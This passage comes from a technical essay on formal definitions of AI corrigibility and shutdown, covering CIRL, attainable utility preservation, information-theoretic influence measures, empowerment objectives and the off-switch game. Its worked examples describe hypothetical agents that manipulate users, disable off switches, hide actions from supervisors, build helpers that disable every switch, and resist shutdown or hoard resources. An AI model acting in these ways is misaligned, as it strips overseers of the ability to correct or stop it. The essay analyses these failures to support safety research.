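The third proposal, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), gives the AI the goal of maximising the person's utility, which it must learn from her behaviour. In the chatbot example, "respect and obey" and "manipulate and invert" both yield ½, so a CIRL bot has no reason to prefer the honest policy. If users also gained 0.1 from being manipulated, perhaps because the manipulation is flattering, the bot would choose "manipulate and invert". If the manipulation then failed to affect users' requests, their average utility would be −0.4.

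Carey and Everitt's own counterexample works in a similar way. A person has one of three preferences, and manipulation scrambles her requests in one of two ways. The AI manipulates her, then decodes her requests by assuming the scrambling it thinks more likely. If it guesses wrong, she ends up worse off than under shutdown. An AI that doesn't manipulate her and does what she asks serves her well in both cases.

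| Design | What it achieves | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak shutdown instructability | Indifference leaves the person vigilant, obedience stays possible after the first decision, any request might come, and shutdown is never harmful on average |
| Causal indifference | Shutdown instructability | Indifference leaves the person vigilant and the AI cautious, and some obedient policy exists |
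| CIRL | Shutdown alignment | The AI learns the person's values exactly, knows what she has observed and controls its own shutdown, and she never asks for shutdown needlessly |
| Constrained optimisation | Shutdown instructability | Some policy meets all three conditions, and the AI can tell which policies do |

The last row is Carey and Everitt's new algorithm. It takes any reward function *R* and chooses

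the policy with the highest E[*R*], among policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious.

Suppose *R* is the time users spend chatting. Without the constraints, the bot never stops. With them, it may respect and obey or shut down regardless. The algorithm chooses to respect and obey because this keeps half the users talking. The proof that the algorithm works is immediate because the constraints are the definition.

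The algorithm shows that, in this model at least, an agent can compare plans by their results and still accept shutdown. TurnTrout's contradiction doesn't arise, because the constraints concern how the AI would respond to requests and not just which final state it reaches. Carey proposes investigating whether controllable AI is possible by checking whether an AI could meet specifications like this one in plausible environments. By that standard, the chatbot example is encouraging but very limited, since its designers know exactly what its users value.

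### The definition needs the answer in advance

Carey and Everitt acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. Designers would need to know that function to use the algorithm directly, but corrigibility was supposed to protect people when designers get the function wrong. If designers did know it, they could build an AI that maximises it. Instructions would then be unnecessary, or at least much less useful, though Carey and Everitt note that instructions could still help with non-obstruction.

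Suppose the chatbot's designers wrongly think that everyone enjoys chatting, so that *U* = *S*. Suppose also that manipulation makes every user ask to continue, instead of reversing requests. Under the designers' assumption, continuing is never worse than shutdown, so no user ever needs to request shutdown and all users count as vigilant. The policy of manipulating users and then obeying them passes all three constraints, because the designers' mistake has disabled the safeguard meant to catch it. The policy also keeps everyone talking, so the algorithm chooses it, and the users who wanted to leave each lose 1.

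Vigilance requires the AI to know only whether continuing would be worse than stopping in each situation, not the full utility function. But an AI that knew this could stop at the right moments without being asked, so the request would still be redundant.

A more promising approach is to make vigilance likely without calculating it. Someone who understands what an AI is going to do can often recognise when to stop it, even if neither she nor its designers could write down her utility function. Carey and Everitt suggest that AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, that training could teach an AI to explain the consequences of its plans in detail, and that tools for inspecting its internal workings could help detect lies. But they expect some of these methods to fall short, because the theorem requires the person to be vigilant with probability 1. Nobody has shown how much of the guarantee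 still holds if she is vigilant 99% of the time, though the charming bot example suggests that this depends on how bad the outcomes can be in the remaining 1% of cases.

Obedience doesn't depend on the person's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. For a simple machine, pulling the plug is enough. Suddenly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has delegated its work to other agents might achieve nothing. Carey and Everitt want shutdown to mean that the AI stops influencing the world and responsibly hands control back to the user.

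To make a system cautious, the paper points to methods that favour actions with small or reversible effects. One is Turner's attainable utility preservation, which doesn't require knowing the person's utility function.

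## Do penalties on changing attainable utility produce corrigibility?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) leaves the agent's task unchanged but penalizes the agent for changing what it could achieve. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot whose designers have got its goal slightly wrong. They can correct the goal later, but that won't repair any expensive machinery the robot has already broken. A robot that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody yet knows what that is.

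### The formula

When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, it receives

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*),

where *R* is the ordinary task reward and

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = |*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) − *Q*₁(*s*, ∅)| + … + |*Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ₙ(*s*, ∅)|.

∅ stands for doing nothing. The designer chooses *n* auxiliary goals, often at random. *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) is the agent's attainable utility for the first goal, meaning the most utility it could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent never has to pursue the goal. Scale is the sum of the attainable utilities after doing nothing, and dividing by it turns the penalty into a proportion. The weight λ determines how much the penalty matters compared with the task.

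A more obvious measure of harm would be the change in what people can achieve, as in non-obstruction. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced AUP, uses the agent's own abilities as a stand-in because human ones are complicated to formalise, and reports that this leads to better behaviour. If an agent turns the planet into paperclips, its other attainable utilities fall because it can't do much else afterwards, and if it seizes resources, they rise. AUP penalises both changes. But a robot that cruelly insults its supervisor harms her without becoming any more or less capable, so AUP doesn't penalise it.

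### A robot about to lose power

A supervisor is about to switch off a robot that has two auxiliary goals, watering plants and sorting letters. If the robot does nothing, it could earn at most 0.5 on each before the shutdown. If it disables the switch, it could earn 5 from the plants or 3 from the letters, and it could also fetch a coffee worth 1.

Disabling the switch changes the two attainable utilities by 4.5 and 2.5, for a penalty of 7. The scale is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the robot loses 4.69 to gain a coffee worth 1. On another day, when nobody plans to switch the robot off, doing nothing leaves the attainable utilities at 5 and 3. If fetching coffee doesn't affect them, the totals are:

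| Action | Shutdown is coming | No shutdown is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Switch itself off at once | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Disable the switch and fetch coffee | −3.69 | 1 |
| Fetch coffee without touching the switch | Not possible | 1 |

The robot accepts a shutdown that is coming and has no reason to cause one otherwise. No fixed value for the Off state gave the coffee robot both properties in every office. However, the tie in the last column means that when no shutdown is coming, the robot can disable its switch without lowering its score.

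### The Correction experiment

Turner and colleagues tested an AUP agent and several variants in a small grid world called Correction and in four other grids. In Correction, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a green square, but it shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off switch. It can't reach the square in two steps, so the best result is that it leaves the switch alone and never completes its task. The main AUP agent had a perfect model of the grid, planned nine steps ahead and used 30 random auxiliary rewards.

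| Agent | How it calculates the penalty | Correction | Failures in the other grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Compares each action with doing nothing from that step on | Passes | None |
| Inaction AUP | Compares with never having acted | Passes | Saves a vase for a reward, then puts it back to be destroyed |
| Starting-state AUP | Compares with the start | Fails | Blocks a moving pallet that it should leave alone |
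| Decrease AUP | Counts only losses of ability | Fails | None |
| Relative reachability | Counts only lost access to states, compared with never having acted | Fails | Puts the vase back |
| Model-free AUP | Compares with a single step of doing nothing | Fails | None |
| Standard | No penalty | Fails | Pushes a crate into a corner and bumps into a person |

Decrease AUP fails because it penalises the agent only for becoming less able to do things, and staying on leaves the agent more able than shutdown would. This is why the standard formula penalises changes in both directions. Starting-state AUP fails because the agent was on at the start, so staying on doesn't count as a change.

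Model-free AUP fails because it assumes that the agent could wait one step and still disable the switch at the next. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an auxiliary goal that rewards the agent with 1 for every step it is on. If each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before, staying on forever is worth 250. They calculate that the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 when compared with waiting one step, but would be roughly 250 when compared with actual shutdown. The one-step penalty would be zero if the agent earned its usual 1 while it waited.

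This variant leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1. But at that weight, an AUP agent never reaches the goal in any grid that has one, because reaching the goal ends the game and reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent's net reward is 1 − λ, which is negative.

Turner and colleagues conclude that AUP agents are significantly easier to correct. Their result supports this for an agent that has a perfect model and faces imminent shutdown. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended AUP to much larger game worlds, where a single random auxiliary reward was enough. But those experiments measured damage to the surroundings, so they add little evidence about shutdown.

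### Back to the coloured letters

TurnTrout discussed attainable utility preservation (AUP) in his incoherence post because it avoids one of the proof's premises, that each ending's value stays the same whatever the dynamics are. AUP recalculates these values from what would happen if the agent did nothing.

Suppose the three auxiliary goals are to stand at A, at B and at C. An agent that people have corrected to A must stay there, so it can achieve only the first goal, and its abilities are (1, 0, 0). An agent corrected to C has (0, 0, 1), and an uncorrected agent has (1, 1, 1) if we ignore the time it takes to walk between letters. TurnTrout calculates these abilities as if the game never ended, because otherwise no agent could do anything after the last step.

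Let the task rewards for A, B and C be 1, 2 and 5, leave out the scaling, and set λ to 3. If people plan to correct the agent to A, doing nothing leaves its abilities for A, B and C at (1, 0, 0). Disabling the correction and going to C changes two of these abilities by 1 each, so the penalty is 6 and the agent ends up with 5 − 6 = −1, compared with 1 for accepting the correction.

| Ending | People plan to correct to A | People plan to correct to C | No correction planned |
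|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected to A | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Corrected to C | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Uncorrected, at C | −1 | −1 | 5 |

The agent accepts a correction to either A or C, and doesn't provoke a correction when nobody plans one. It also doesn't persuade people to choose C when they were going to choose A. In each case the good choice is strictly best. Being corrected to A is better than being uncorrected at C in the first column and worse in the other two, so no single ranking of these endings could produce this behaviour.

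However, the penalty's effect depends on the auxiliary goals. If the only auxiliary goal were to stay switched on, corrected and uncorrected agents would be equally able to achieve it, so no action would incur a penalty. An agent facing a correction to A would then disable the correction and walk to C.

### Has AUP escaped from coherence?

TurnTrout points out that within any one column, the agent is an ordinary VNM-coherent maximiser. Its utility function differs between columns, which the axioms allow because they don't require an ending to have the same value in every environment. Someone could also combine the columns into a single utility function over pairs of an ending and what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. AUP therefore escapes the restriction to state-based utility without violating coherence.

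Utility functions over histories avoid the same restriction, but they can justify any behaviour. AUP is more informative because a short rule generates the utility function for each environment, without anyone having to write down the right policy first. The rule works because the environment already contains information about what people want. If they are about to correct the agent to A, doing nothing leads to A.

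This also means that the agent defers to whatever happens by default, whether or not anyone wants it. If a power cut is about to switch off a robot that looks after a patient, AUP penalises the robot for plugging itself into a generator just as it would for disabling its off switch.

### When shutdown is only possible

TurnTrout says that AUP produces this limited corrigibility in a rather narrow range of situations, where the agent would shut down immediately if it did nothing. The office robot example shows what happens outside that range. Let *p* be the probability that the supervisor switches the robot off if it does nothing. Its attainable utilities after doing nothing now add up to 8 − 7*p* on average. If it disables the switch, it gains *p* in expected coffee and incurs a penalty of 0.67 × 7*p* / (8 − 7*p*).

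At *p* = 0.5, disabling the switch would gain the robot 0.5 but incur a penalty of 0.52, so it leaves the switch alone. At *p* = 0.4, the gain is 0.4 and the penalty only 0.36, so it disables the switch. A weight above 8/7 would deter this robot at every probability, but in the grid worlds, weights above 1 kept agents from finishing their tasks.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a milder case, where a person must spend a turn preparing the switch before using it. At first, the agent thinks shutdown is unlikely and stays where it is. When the person reaches for the switch, shutdown becomes the default, and the agent lets it happen. This approach works for an agent with little to gain from acting early. An agent with more at stake has a reason to disable the switch while shutdown still looks unlikely, which is probably when people are paying the least attention.

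### Hiding things and building helpers

*Towards a New Impact Measure* also lists several ways to game the penalty. An agent might delay the effects of its actions until the penalty no longer covers them, or conceal its plans, because people's reactions to a plan can change the agent's abilities too. Suppose the office robot carries coffee in its supervisor's antique china, and she would switch it off if she noticed. Its attainable utilities would then fall from 8 to 1, for a penalty of 0.67 × 7/8, or about 0.59. The penalty therefore gives the robot a reason to hide the cup, in addition to whatever reason its task gives it.

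The post argues that AUP agents will try not to do things that would make people shut them down, but concedes that they may do small bad things if they are practically certain nobody will find out. It suggests penalising any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its main goal than doing nothing would. This might catch some tricks, but it wouldn't penalise hiding the cup, because that helps the robot deliver coffee by keeping its supervisor from switching it off.

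A bigger problem is that a robot could build a helper that stays out of the first robot's way if the first robot ever starts watering plants or sorting letters, and otherwise gets coffee by any means. AUP measures the first robot's abilities by how well it would do if it pursued the plants or the letters. The helper would stay out of the way in those cases, so building it need not change the first robot's measured abilities. Once the helper is running, the first robot does nothing, which never incurs a penalty, and the helper can disable every switch in the building.

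The forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that helpers completely undermine every penalty that compares each action with doing nothing at that step. If the comparison is with never having acted, a helper makes no difference to penalties that don't single out one particular agent. But AUP's penalty does single one out, because it measures that agent's own abilities. Switching to this comparison would also bring back the problem with the vase, since only the step-by-step comparison passed all five grid tests.

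This is a serious failure by the standards of Soares and colleagues, who required any agent that a corrigible agent creates to be corrigible too. TurnTrout says AUP falls far short of robust corrigibility, though he thinks the way it avoids the incoherence proof is important. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, likewise presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, and says he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

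### Newer penalties

AUP also requires the agent to know the best it could do for each auxiliary goal, which is rarely possible outside small worlds. Nayebi's later version uses the agent's beliefs instead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces attainable utility with scores from a group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for the proposed action and for a cautious alternative.

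Overman and Bayati's method adjusts λ as it runs. With a target of one harmful action in twenty and a step size of 0.1, each harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so the changes cancel out when one action in twenty is harmful. They prove that the long-run rate of harm won't exceed the target if the cautious alternative is always safe and the system can observe the harm it does. In their coding experiment, the rate of sabotaged code stayed close to the target, but the agent solved far fewer problems than it did without oversight.

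This gives designers a principled way to choose λ, which the original method lacked. It works better for frequent, recoverable mistakes than for shutdown, because an agent that has disabled its off switch may not let anyone raise λ. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

Training on penalties can also teach a model to do nothing, which *RLVP* (2026) calls the inaction trap. If a model fails at every attempt, it learns nothing from the task reward and may learn only from the penalty, which is easiest to avoid by not acting. AUP seems especially exposed to this, because it never penalises doing nothing. *RLVP* recommends keeping the task reward as the main signal and penalising only specific bad actions that a machine can check for. But it's much harder for a machine to check whether a robot has talked somebody out of using its off switch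 than whether it has touched the switch.

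## Can corrigibility be measured as human influence over the AI?

Attainable utility preservation measures what a robot can do, but not what people can do to the robot. Turner also tried measuring people's influence in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), which uses a quantity from information theory to score an AI by how many different policies people could still install in it.

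### A lamp and a switch

Suppose someone sets a lamp's two-way switch by tossing a fair coin. Before looking at the lamp, an observer faces two equally likely possibilities, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. If the lamp follows the switch, seeing the lamp removes that uncertainty. The *mutual information* between two things is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

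I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is what remains after learning Y. Here it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the lamp flickers at random, it is zero.

Mutual information is also zero if the person always leaves the switch up, even though the wiring works, because there is no uncertainty to remove. *Channel capacity* avoids this by taking the highest mutual information over every way of choosing the switch's position. A working wire has a capacity of one bit, however rarely anyone uses it. A wire that always reverses the signal also has a capacity of one bit, since a dark lamp means that the switch is up. A wire that reverses the signal one time in ten has a capacity of about 0.53 bits.

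### Turner's measure

Turner replaces the switch with the person's policy and the lamp with the AI's policy at a later time. The environment includes a rule for how actions change policies. For example, typing at a terminal might rewrite the AI's program. The *policy-modification corrigibility* of an AI at time *t*, measured at a later time *n*, is

max over *p* of I(person's policy at *t*; AI's policy at *n*),

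given the current state and the AI's current policy. Here *p* ranges over all ways of assigning probabilities to the policies that the person could think of and follow.

Suppose a person can type "go to A" or "go to B" at a terminal, and the AI's old policy is to stay where it is.

| What the AI does | Policy after she types A | Policy after she types B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the change | Go to A | Go to B | 1 bit |
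| Disables her or the terminal first | Stay | Stay | 0 bits |
| Blocks the change half the time | Go to A or stay | Go to B or stay | ½ bit |
| Installs the opposite | Go to B | Go to A | 1 bit |

If she could also type "go to C", an AI that accepted every change would score log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Turner wanted this kind of gradation. His incoherence post only classified an agent as corrigible or not to a particular correction. But an agent can be corrigible to a correction and still score zero. If people are certain to correct an agent to A, accepting the correction scores zero, just as disabling it does, because the agent's later policy doesn't depend on theirs.

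Turner stresses that the measure compares policies, not actions. A robot that jumps left whenever a person jumps left scores low, even though anyone watching the robot could tell which way the person had jumped. It scores low because its policy, "copy the person", stays the same whatever the person does.

This makes sense for a mimic, but the same reasoning oddly gives an obedient robot a score of zero. If the robot's permanent policy is "do what she says, and shut down when told", her instructions change its actions but not its policy. Carey and Everitt's honest, obedient chatbot would score zero as well. The score also depends on how an instruction is stored. An instruction that rewrites the robot's program changes its policy, but one saved to memory doesn't if memory counts as part of the state. Turner's measure is about reprogramming, which is only part of what people mean by correction.

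In Turner's example, a person and an AI decide whether to paint a room red or blue. The AI can persuade her, manipulate her with some chance of success, disable her terminal, or force a colour. Persuasion doesn't lower the score, because she has policies that ignore it. But under almost every reward that depends only on the state, some optimal policy forces a colour, which gives the lowest score. This restates his incoherence result in terms of a numerical score. Turner remarks that only indifference methods seem even to allow corrigible policies to be optimal here.

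### What the number leaves out

An AI that makes the opposite change to the one people ask for scores as well on this measure as one that complies. Turner acknowledges this, and also that the measure doesn't account for what people lose by correcting the AI. For example, an AI that kills a person just before making the change she asked for still gets the maximum score.

The measure also doesn't depend on whether people understand their choices. A terminal with two unlabelled buttons that install different policies gives one bit of control even to someone who doesn't know which button does which. Manipulation can also leave the score unchanged. If an AI tricks everyone who wants policy A into asking for B, and everyone who wants B into asking for A, the score is still one bit, whereas an AI that always installs the same policy, whatever people want, scores zero.

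A commenter pointed out that bad policies may far outnumber good ones, say 10⁵⁰ to 10³⁰. Letting people choose freely among the bad ones would then score about 166 bits, compared with only about 100 for the good ones. The commenter wanted to weight changes by how much people care about them, and thought non-obstruction captures this much better.

tailcalled, commenting on the same post, asked what would happen if an AI tried to maximise the score. Important changes might stop it from finding further ways to be changed, so it would start by offering trivial ones, such as changes to its behaviour in situations that never arise. Twenty settings of that kind are worth 20 bits, and a working off switch is worth one.

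The maximum over *p* is also a problem because it includes policies that nobody would follow. An AI could score highly by promising to do whatever people ask, provided that they first enter a torture chamber. Restricting the measure to "reasonable" human policies is hard. tailcalled imagines a person locked in a box with a computer that gives complete control over the AI to anyone who enters the password. Entering the right password is one of the person's possible policies, so they count as very influential.

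The score also depends on the time *n*. If someone can change one bit of the program per turn, the score can be no more than one after one turn but may reach ten after ten turns. Anyone using the measure as a goal would have to pick a time or add up the scores for many times, and Turner's definition gives no reason to prefer either.

Turner replied that he was proposing a measurement, not a solution, and that it captures only a "shard" of corrigibility. He agreed that having a clever AI optimise it would be unsafe. This answers most of these objections, since many useful measurements are bad targets. It doesn't answer the objection about reversed instructions, which make the measurement misleading even when nobody optimises it.

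### Asking for the right effect

tailcalled's own stop-button proposal avoids the reversal problem, because an AI that does the opposite of what people want fails in both of its imagined worlds. It also leaves the AI nothing to gain from manipulating people, whereas Turner's measure, as tailcalled objected, handles manipulation only if somebody has already written into the environment which actions count as manipulative.

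The difficulty comes when people want more than a stop button. In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled considers an AI that plans the food for a meetup. In each round of training, the designers secretly pick a dish, make simulated people ask for it, and reward the AI if those people get it. The AI learns to listen to people because their requests are its only evidence about the secret dish.

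Real people react to suggestions. If the AI proposes a meat dish, somebody may immediately raise an ethical objection. In training, an objection could follow a suggestion only by coincidence. If that happens one time in ten, six in a row would occur once in a million rounds, so training hardly penalises an AI for behaving badly after six of them. A real conversation might produce six reactions in five minutes. The AI could then conclude that people's remarks are responses to its own behaviour and contain no information about the secret dish, so it has no reason to respect them.

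tailcalled credits the argument to Nate Soares and thinks that the stop button may escape it, because the AI shuts down at the first sign that anyone wants it to. For continuous control, tailcalled had found no fix that would scale. This is a serious limit, since most correction is a conversation.

### Harms's measure of power

Max Harms wants to build an AI whose only goal is corrigibility, which he believes is a single, simple concept. His 2024 sequence of posts opens with *0. CAST*, short for "Corrigibility as Singular Target", and includes a formula for the goal. It starts from a person's power. Roughly, Alice has power if the world goes better by her values when she acts on those values than when she acts on random ones:

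power = E[*v*(*d*)] − E[*v*(*d*′)].

Here *v* is Alice's values, *d* is what happens when she acts on *v*, and *d*′ is what happens when she acts on random values *v*′. In both cases, anyone who reads her values directly, such as from her face, sees *v*′. This is meant to ensure that the measure counts only the influence she has through her actions.

In Harms's example, Alice is a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. If she ordered according to random values, the average meal would be worth 13.3 to her.

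| Servants | Acting on her own values | Acting on random values | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the right dish 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her orders and read her face | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

In reality, the face-readers would serve Alice pizza every time. Harms's measure still gives her no power, because nothing she does makes a difference. Turner's measure couldn't distinguish good service from reversed orders, but Harms's can, because bringing Alice the dish she least wants lowers the first average.

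The full measure, which Harms calls empowerment, averages power over many possible values and subtracts what that average would be if the AI did nothing. He draws the possible values from a fixed distribution that favours simple ones, because if he used the actual probabilities of people's values, an AI could raise its score by making those values more random.

An AI might also increase people's power by changing what they want, so Harms multiplies by a second factor:

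corrigibility = empowerment × similarity.

Similarity compares the values people are likely to have under the AI's policy with those they would have if it did nothing. It is 1 if the two distributions are the same and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose an honest plan adds 40 to people's power and has a similarity of 0.9, while a plan that brainwashes them adds 60 and has a similarity of 0.2. Multiplying the added power by the similarity gives the honest plan a score of 36 and the brainwashing plan a score of 12.

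### Which changes of mind are unwanted?

The similarity factor penalizes every change. If someone asks for a lesson on the history of philosophy and the lesson changes her mind, the AI's score falls. Harms recognizes that the AI might even make people unlearn what it had taught them.

Comparing with an AI that does nothing causes further problems. If a propagandist would have won people over in the AI's absence, protecting them moves their values away from what they would have been. In discussion, Harms conceded that the AI couldn't let people use its tools to defend themselves, and might manipulate them on the propagandist's behalf. He suggested comparing only with an AI that freezes for a moment, because a person's values after the AI has been idle for a minute are close to her current ones. That would let the AI build her a fortress against propaganda if she asked for one, but the comparison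 still doesn't distinguish a good lesson from subtle manipulation.

Another participant in the discussion objected that corrigibility was supposed to spare designers from having to understand human values, yet the formula needs a theory of which changes to those values are legitimate. Harms accepted that the AI would need a rough understanding of human values to avoid disrupting them. Carey and Everitt had the same difficulty with the concept of vigilance.

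### The second servant

In 2025, Harms described a worse flaw, caused by the minus sign. Suppose Alice is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. Her favourite is worth 10, the other drink 0 and a ruined world −100. One servant brings whatever she orders. The other compares her order with the preference her face shows, ruins the world if they match, and brings what she ordered if they don't.

In the formula, the servants see a random face when Alice acts on her own tastes, so the face matches her order half the time. When she acts on random tastes, her face and her order always match because both come from those tastes.

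| Servant | Acting on her own tastes | Acting on random tastes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings what she orders | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Ruins the world if face and order agree | −45 | −100 | 55 |

The destructive servant gets the higher score because subtracting −100 adds 100. Outside the formula, Alice's face and her order agree because both reflect what she wants, and when they agree, the servant ruins the world. The similarity factor doesn't prevent this, because the servant can ruin the world without changing Alice's tastes.

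Dropping the subtracted term changes the scores to 10 and −45, which fixes the example. But Harms worries that an AI with an unclear instruction would then serve whatever values are most typical. If gathering power would serve most values, the AI might do that until somebody clarified the instruction. He kept the formalism only as a cautionary tale, and added a note to *0. CAST* saying that the formalism had "failed catastrophically".

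Minus signs caused similar trouble in Soares and colleagues' compensating term and in Holtman's first version. Subtracting a measure of how well things go in some other case gives the AI a reason to make that case worse. Corrigibility may still be possible to define, but several readers missed the flaw in Harms's formula, which is a reason to distrust formulas that look right.

### Power that nobody may spend

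Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested that an AI that maximises people's power might be corrigible under some definition of empowerment, but he noted that if power means having options, such an AI would never let people use them up. For example, someone who has saved enough to buy any one of eight things has eight options, or three bits of power. Buying a boat would leave her with one option, or zero bits, so the AI would block the sale.

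Harms found a similar problem when he extended his formula to cover future times. Future people might want a powerful, obedient AI, so the AI has a reason to hoard resources for them and perhaps to refuse an early shutdown.

Ngo argues that someone who can never use her power doesn't really have any. He would measure her power by how well she could achieve a goal if she had it, averaged over many goals. An AI that blocks every purchase then scores badly, because she achieves none of those goals. But if designers model this by intervening to change her goal, the AI's best policy may be to wait until her goals "suddenly and inexplicably change" and then pursue the new ones. As in tailcalled's meetup example, the AI learns to respond to an artificial event that real people never produce. Ngo thinks corrigibility is anti-natural and hopes empowerment will prove a more robust concept.

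Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop a definition along these lines. Earlier researchers had defined empowerment as the channel capacity between a person's actions and the resulting states, which was also Turner's inspiration. Heitzig and Potham instead estimate the chance *C* that a person will reach each possible goal, discounted for delay, and define her power as

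log₂ (sum of *C*² over all goals).

The exponent can be any number above 1, and they argue that 2 is a natural choice. Suppose Alice can choose between two certain outcomes. Her power is log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Now suppose she chooses between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes. She can reach any one of the four with probability ½, so her power is log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, although in the second Alice can't reliably get any particular outcome.

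They calculate *C* from a model of how people actually behave, so unlabelled buttons and passwords that nobody knows add little to it. This avoids some of the worst faults of Turner's measure. They also give more weight to people with little power, and argue that an AI with this objective will accept correction without a separate requirement to do so.

Under this objective, an AI that never lets Alice buy anything counts as lowering her power, which is the result Ngo wanted. But the boat is still a problem. If Alice can't resell it, buying it leaves her able to reach fewer goals, so the AI has some reason to make her wait. Shutdown raises the same problem. If the AI expects to be useful for many goals, switching it off reduces people's power, and the AI has to weigh that loss against the value of being an AI that people can switch off. It obeys only if that value is greater than the loss,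 which is a weaker guarantee than Soares and colleagues asked for.

### Must a powerful agent be harder to influence?

One theorem jointly limits human influence over an AI and the AI's influence over the world. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as the information that flows from its observations to its actions, and its *empowerment* as the information that flows from its actions to its later observations. Both are calculated step by step, so they count only the influence of earlier events on later ones. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, because an action by one side is an observation for the other.

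Over the same period, the two can't add up to more than a fixed ceiling:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ *m*.

This is because the two flows add up to the mutual information between the sequence of actions and the sequence of observations, which can't exceed the information either sequence can carry. If each sequence consists of ten two-way choices, the total is at most ten bits. Abel and colleagues show that either flow can reach this maximum, which forces the other to zero.

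They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room the lever does nothing and the light comes on at random, so the mouse can learn a lot from watching the light but can't control it. In the rightmost room the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from watching it. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and can still learn something from watching it.

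The theorem doesn't prove that a powerful AI must be hard to correct, because an instruction to stop or carry on takes only one bit. If an AI exchanges a million bits with the world in a day, obeying that instruction leaves 999,999 bits for everything else. The ceiling limits the amount of information, regardless of its importance. It also applies only to listening and acting within the same period, so an agent can listen in the morning and act in the afternoon.

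Plasticity is also a poor measure of corrigibility. It counts influence from the weather as well as from people, and it is zero in any environment that responds to the agent completely predictably. A robot that shuts down every evening when its supervisor predictably tells it to may therefore have zero plasticity. Abel and colleagues mention a variant that measures how observations influence an agent's choice of policy, which comes close to Turner's measure if the observations are people's corrections. But like Turner's measure, it would not distinguish an AI that does what people asked from one that does the reverse.

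## Can a maximising agent be proved corrigible by design?

A worked design would settle whether a competent planner can accept correction, which measuring people's influence over an AI does not. Holtman's car-factory agent already comes close to such a design. Other researchers have tried to prove that an agent will accept correction if it is unsure of its goal, if it optimises only for its current step, or if it ranks obedience and honesty above its task.

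### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose goal is to satisfy its supervisor's preferences, which it doesn't know exactly. The robot has a plan worth *U* to her. As in Benavoli and colleagues' version, it can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait for her decision.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits, a rational supervisor who knows what the plan is worth to her will allow it only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6. The robot gains 4 by waiting because her decision depends on whether the plan is good, which the robot doesn't know.

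Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational supervisor, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad. The gain over the next best option is the smaller of two quantities:

E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0) and E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0).

Here they are 6 and 4. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off.

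The supervisor's choice has to depend on what the plan is worth. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would act without her. An ordinary model of the environment represents a person this way, as a source of random interruptions like lightning.

This robot is a standard expected-utility maximiser, and its utility can depend on final states alone. TurnTrout's proof doesn't apply to it because it doesn't know the value of each final state in advance. If people correct it towards A, that is evidence that A is good.

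### When the robot stops asking

The result weakens if the supervisor makes mistakes. This table uses the same plan, worth 10 or −10:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Ask a supervisor who never errs | Ask one who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, the robot consults its supervisor only if the supervisor's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot should sometimes bypass a person. For example, a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

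They also consider a more realistic supervisor, who allows the plan with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)). She makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and a larger β makes her less reliable. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop the assumption that beliefs and errors follow a particular formula, and prove that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

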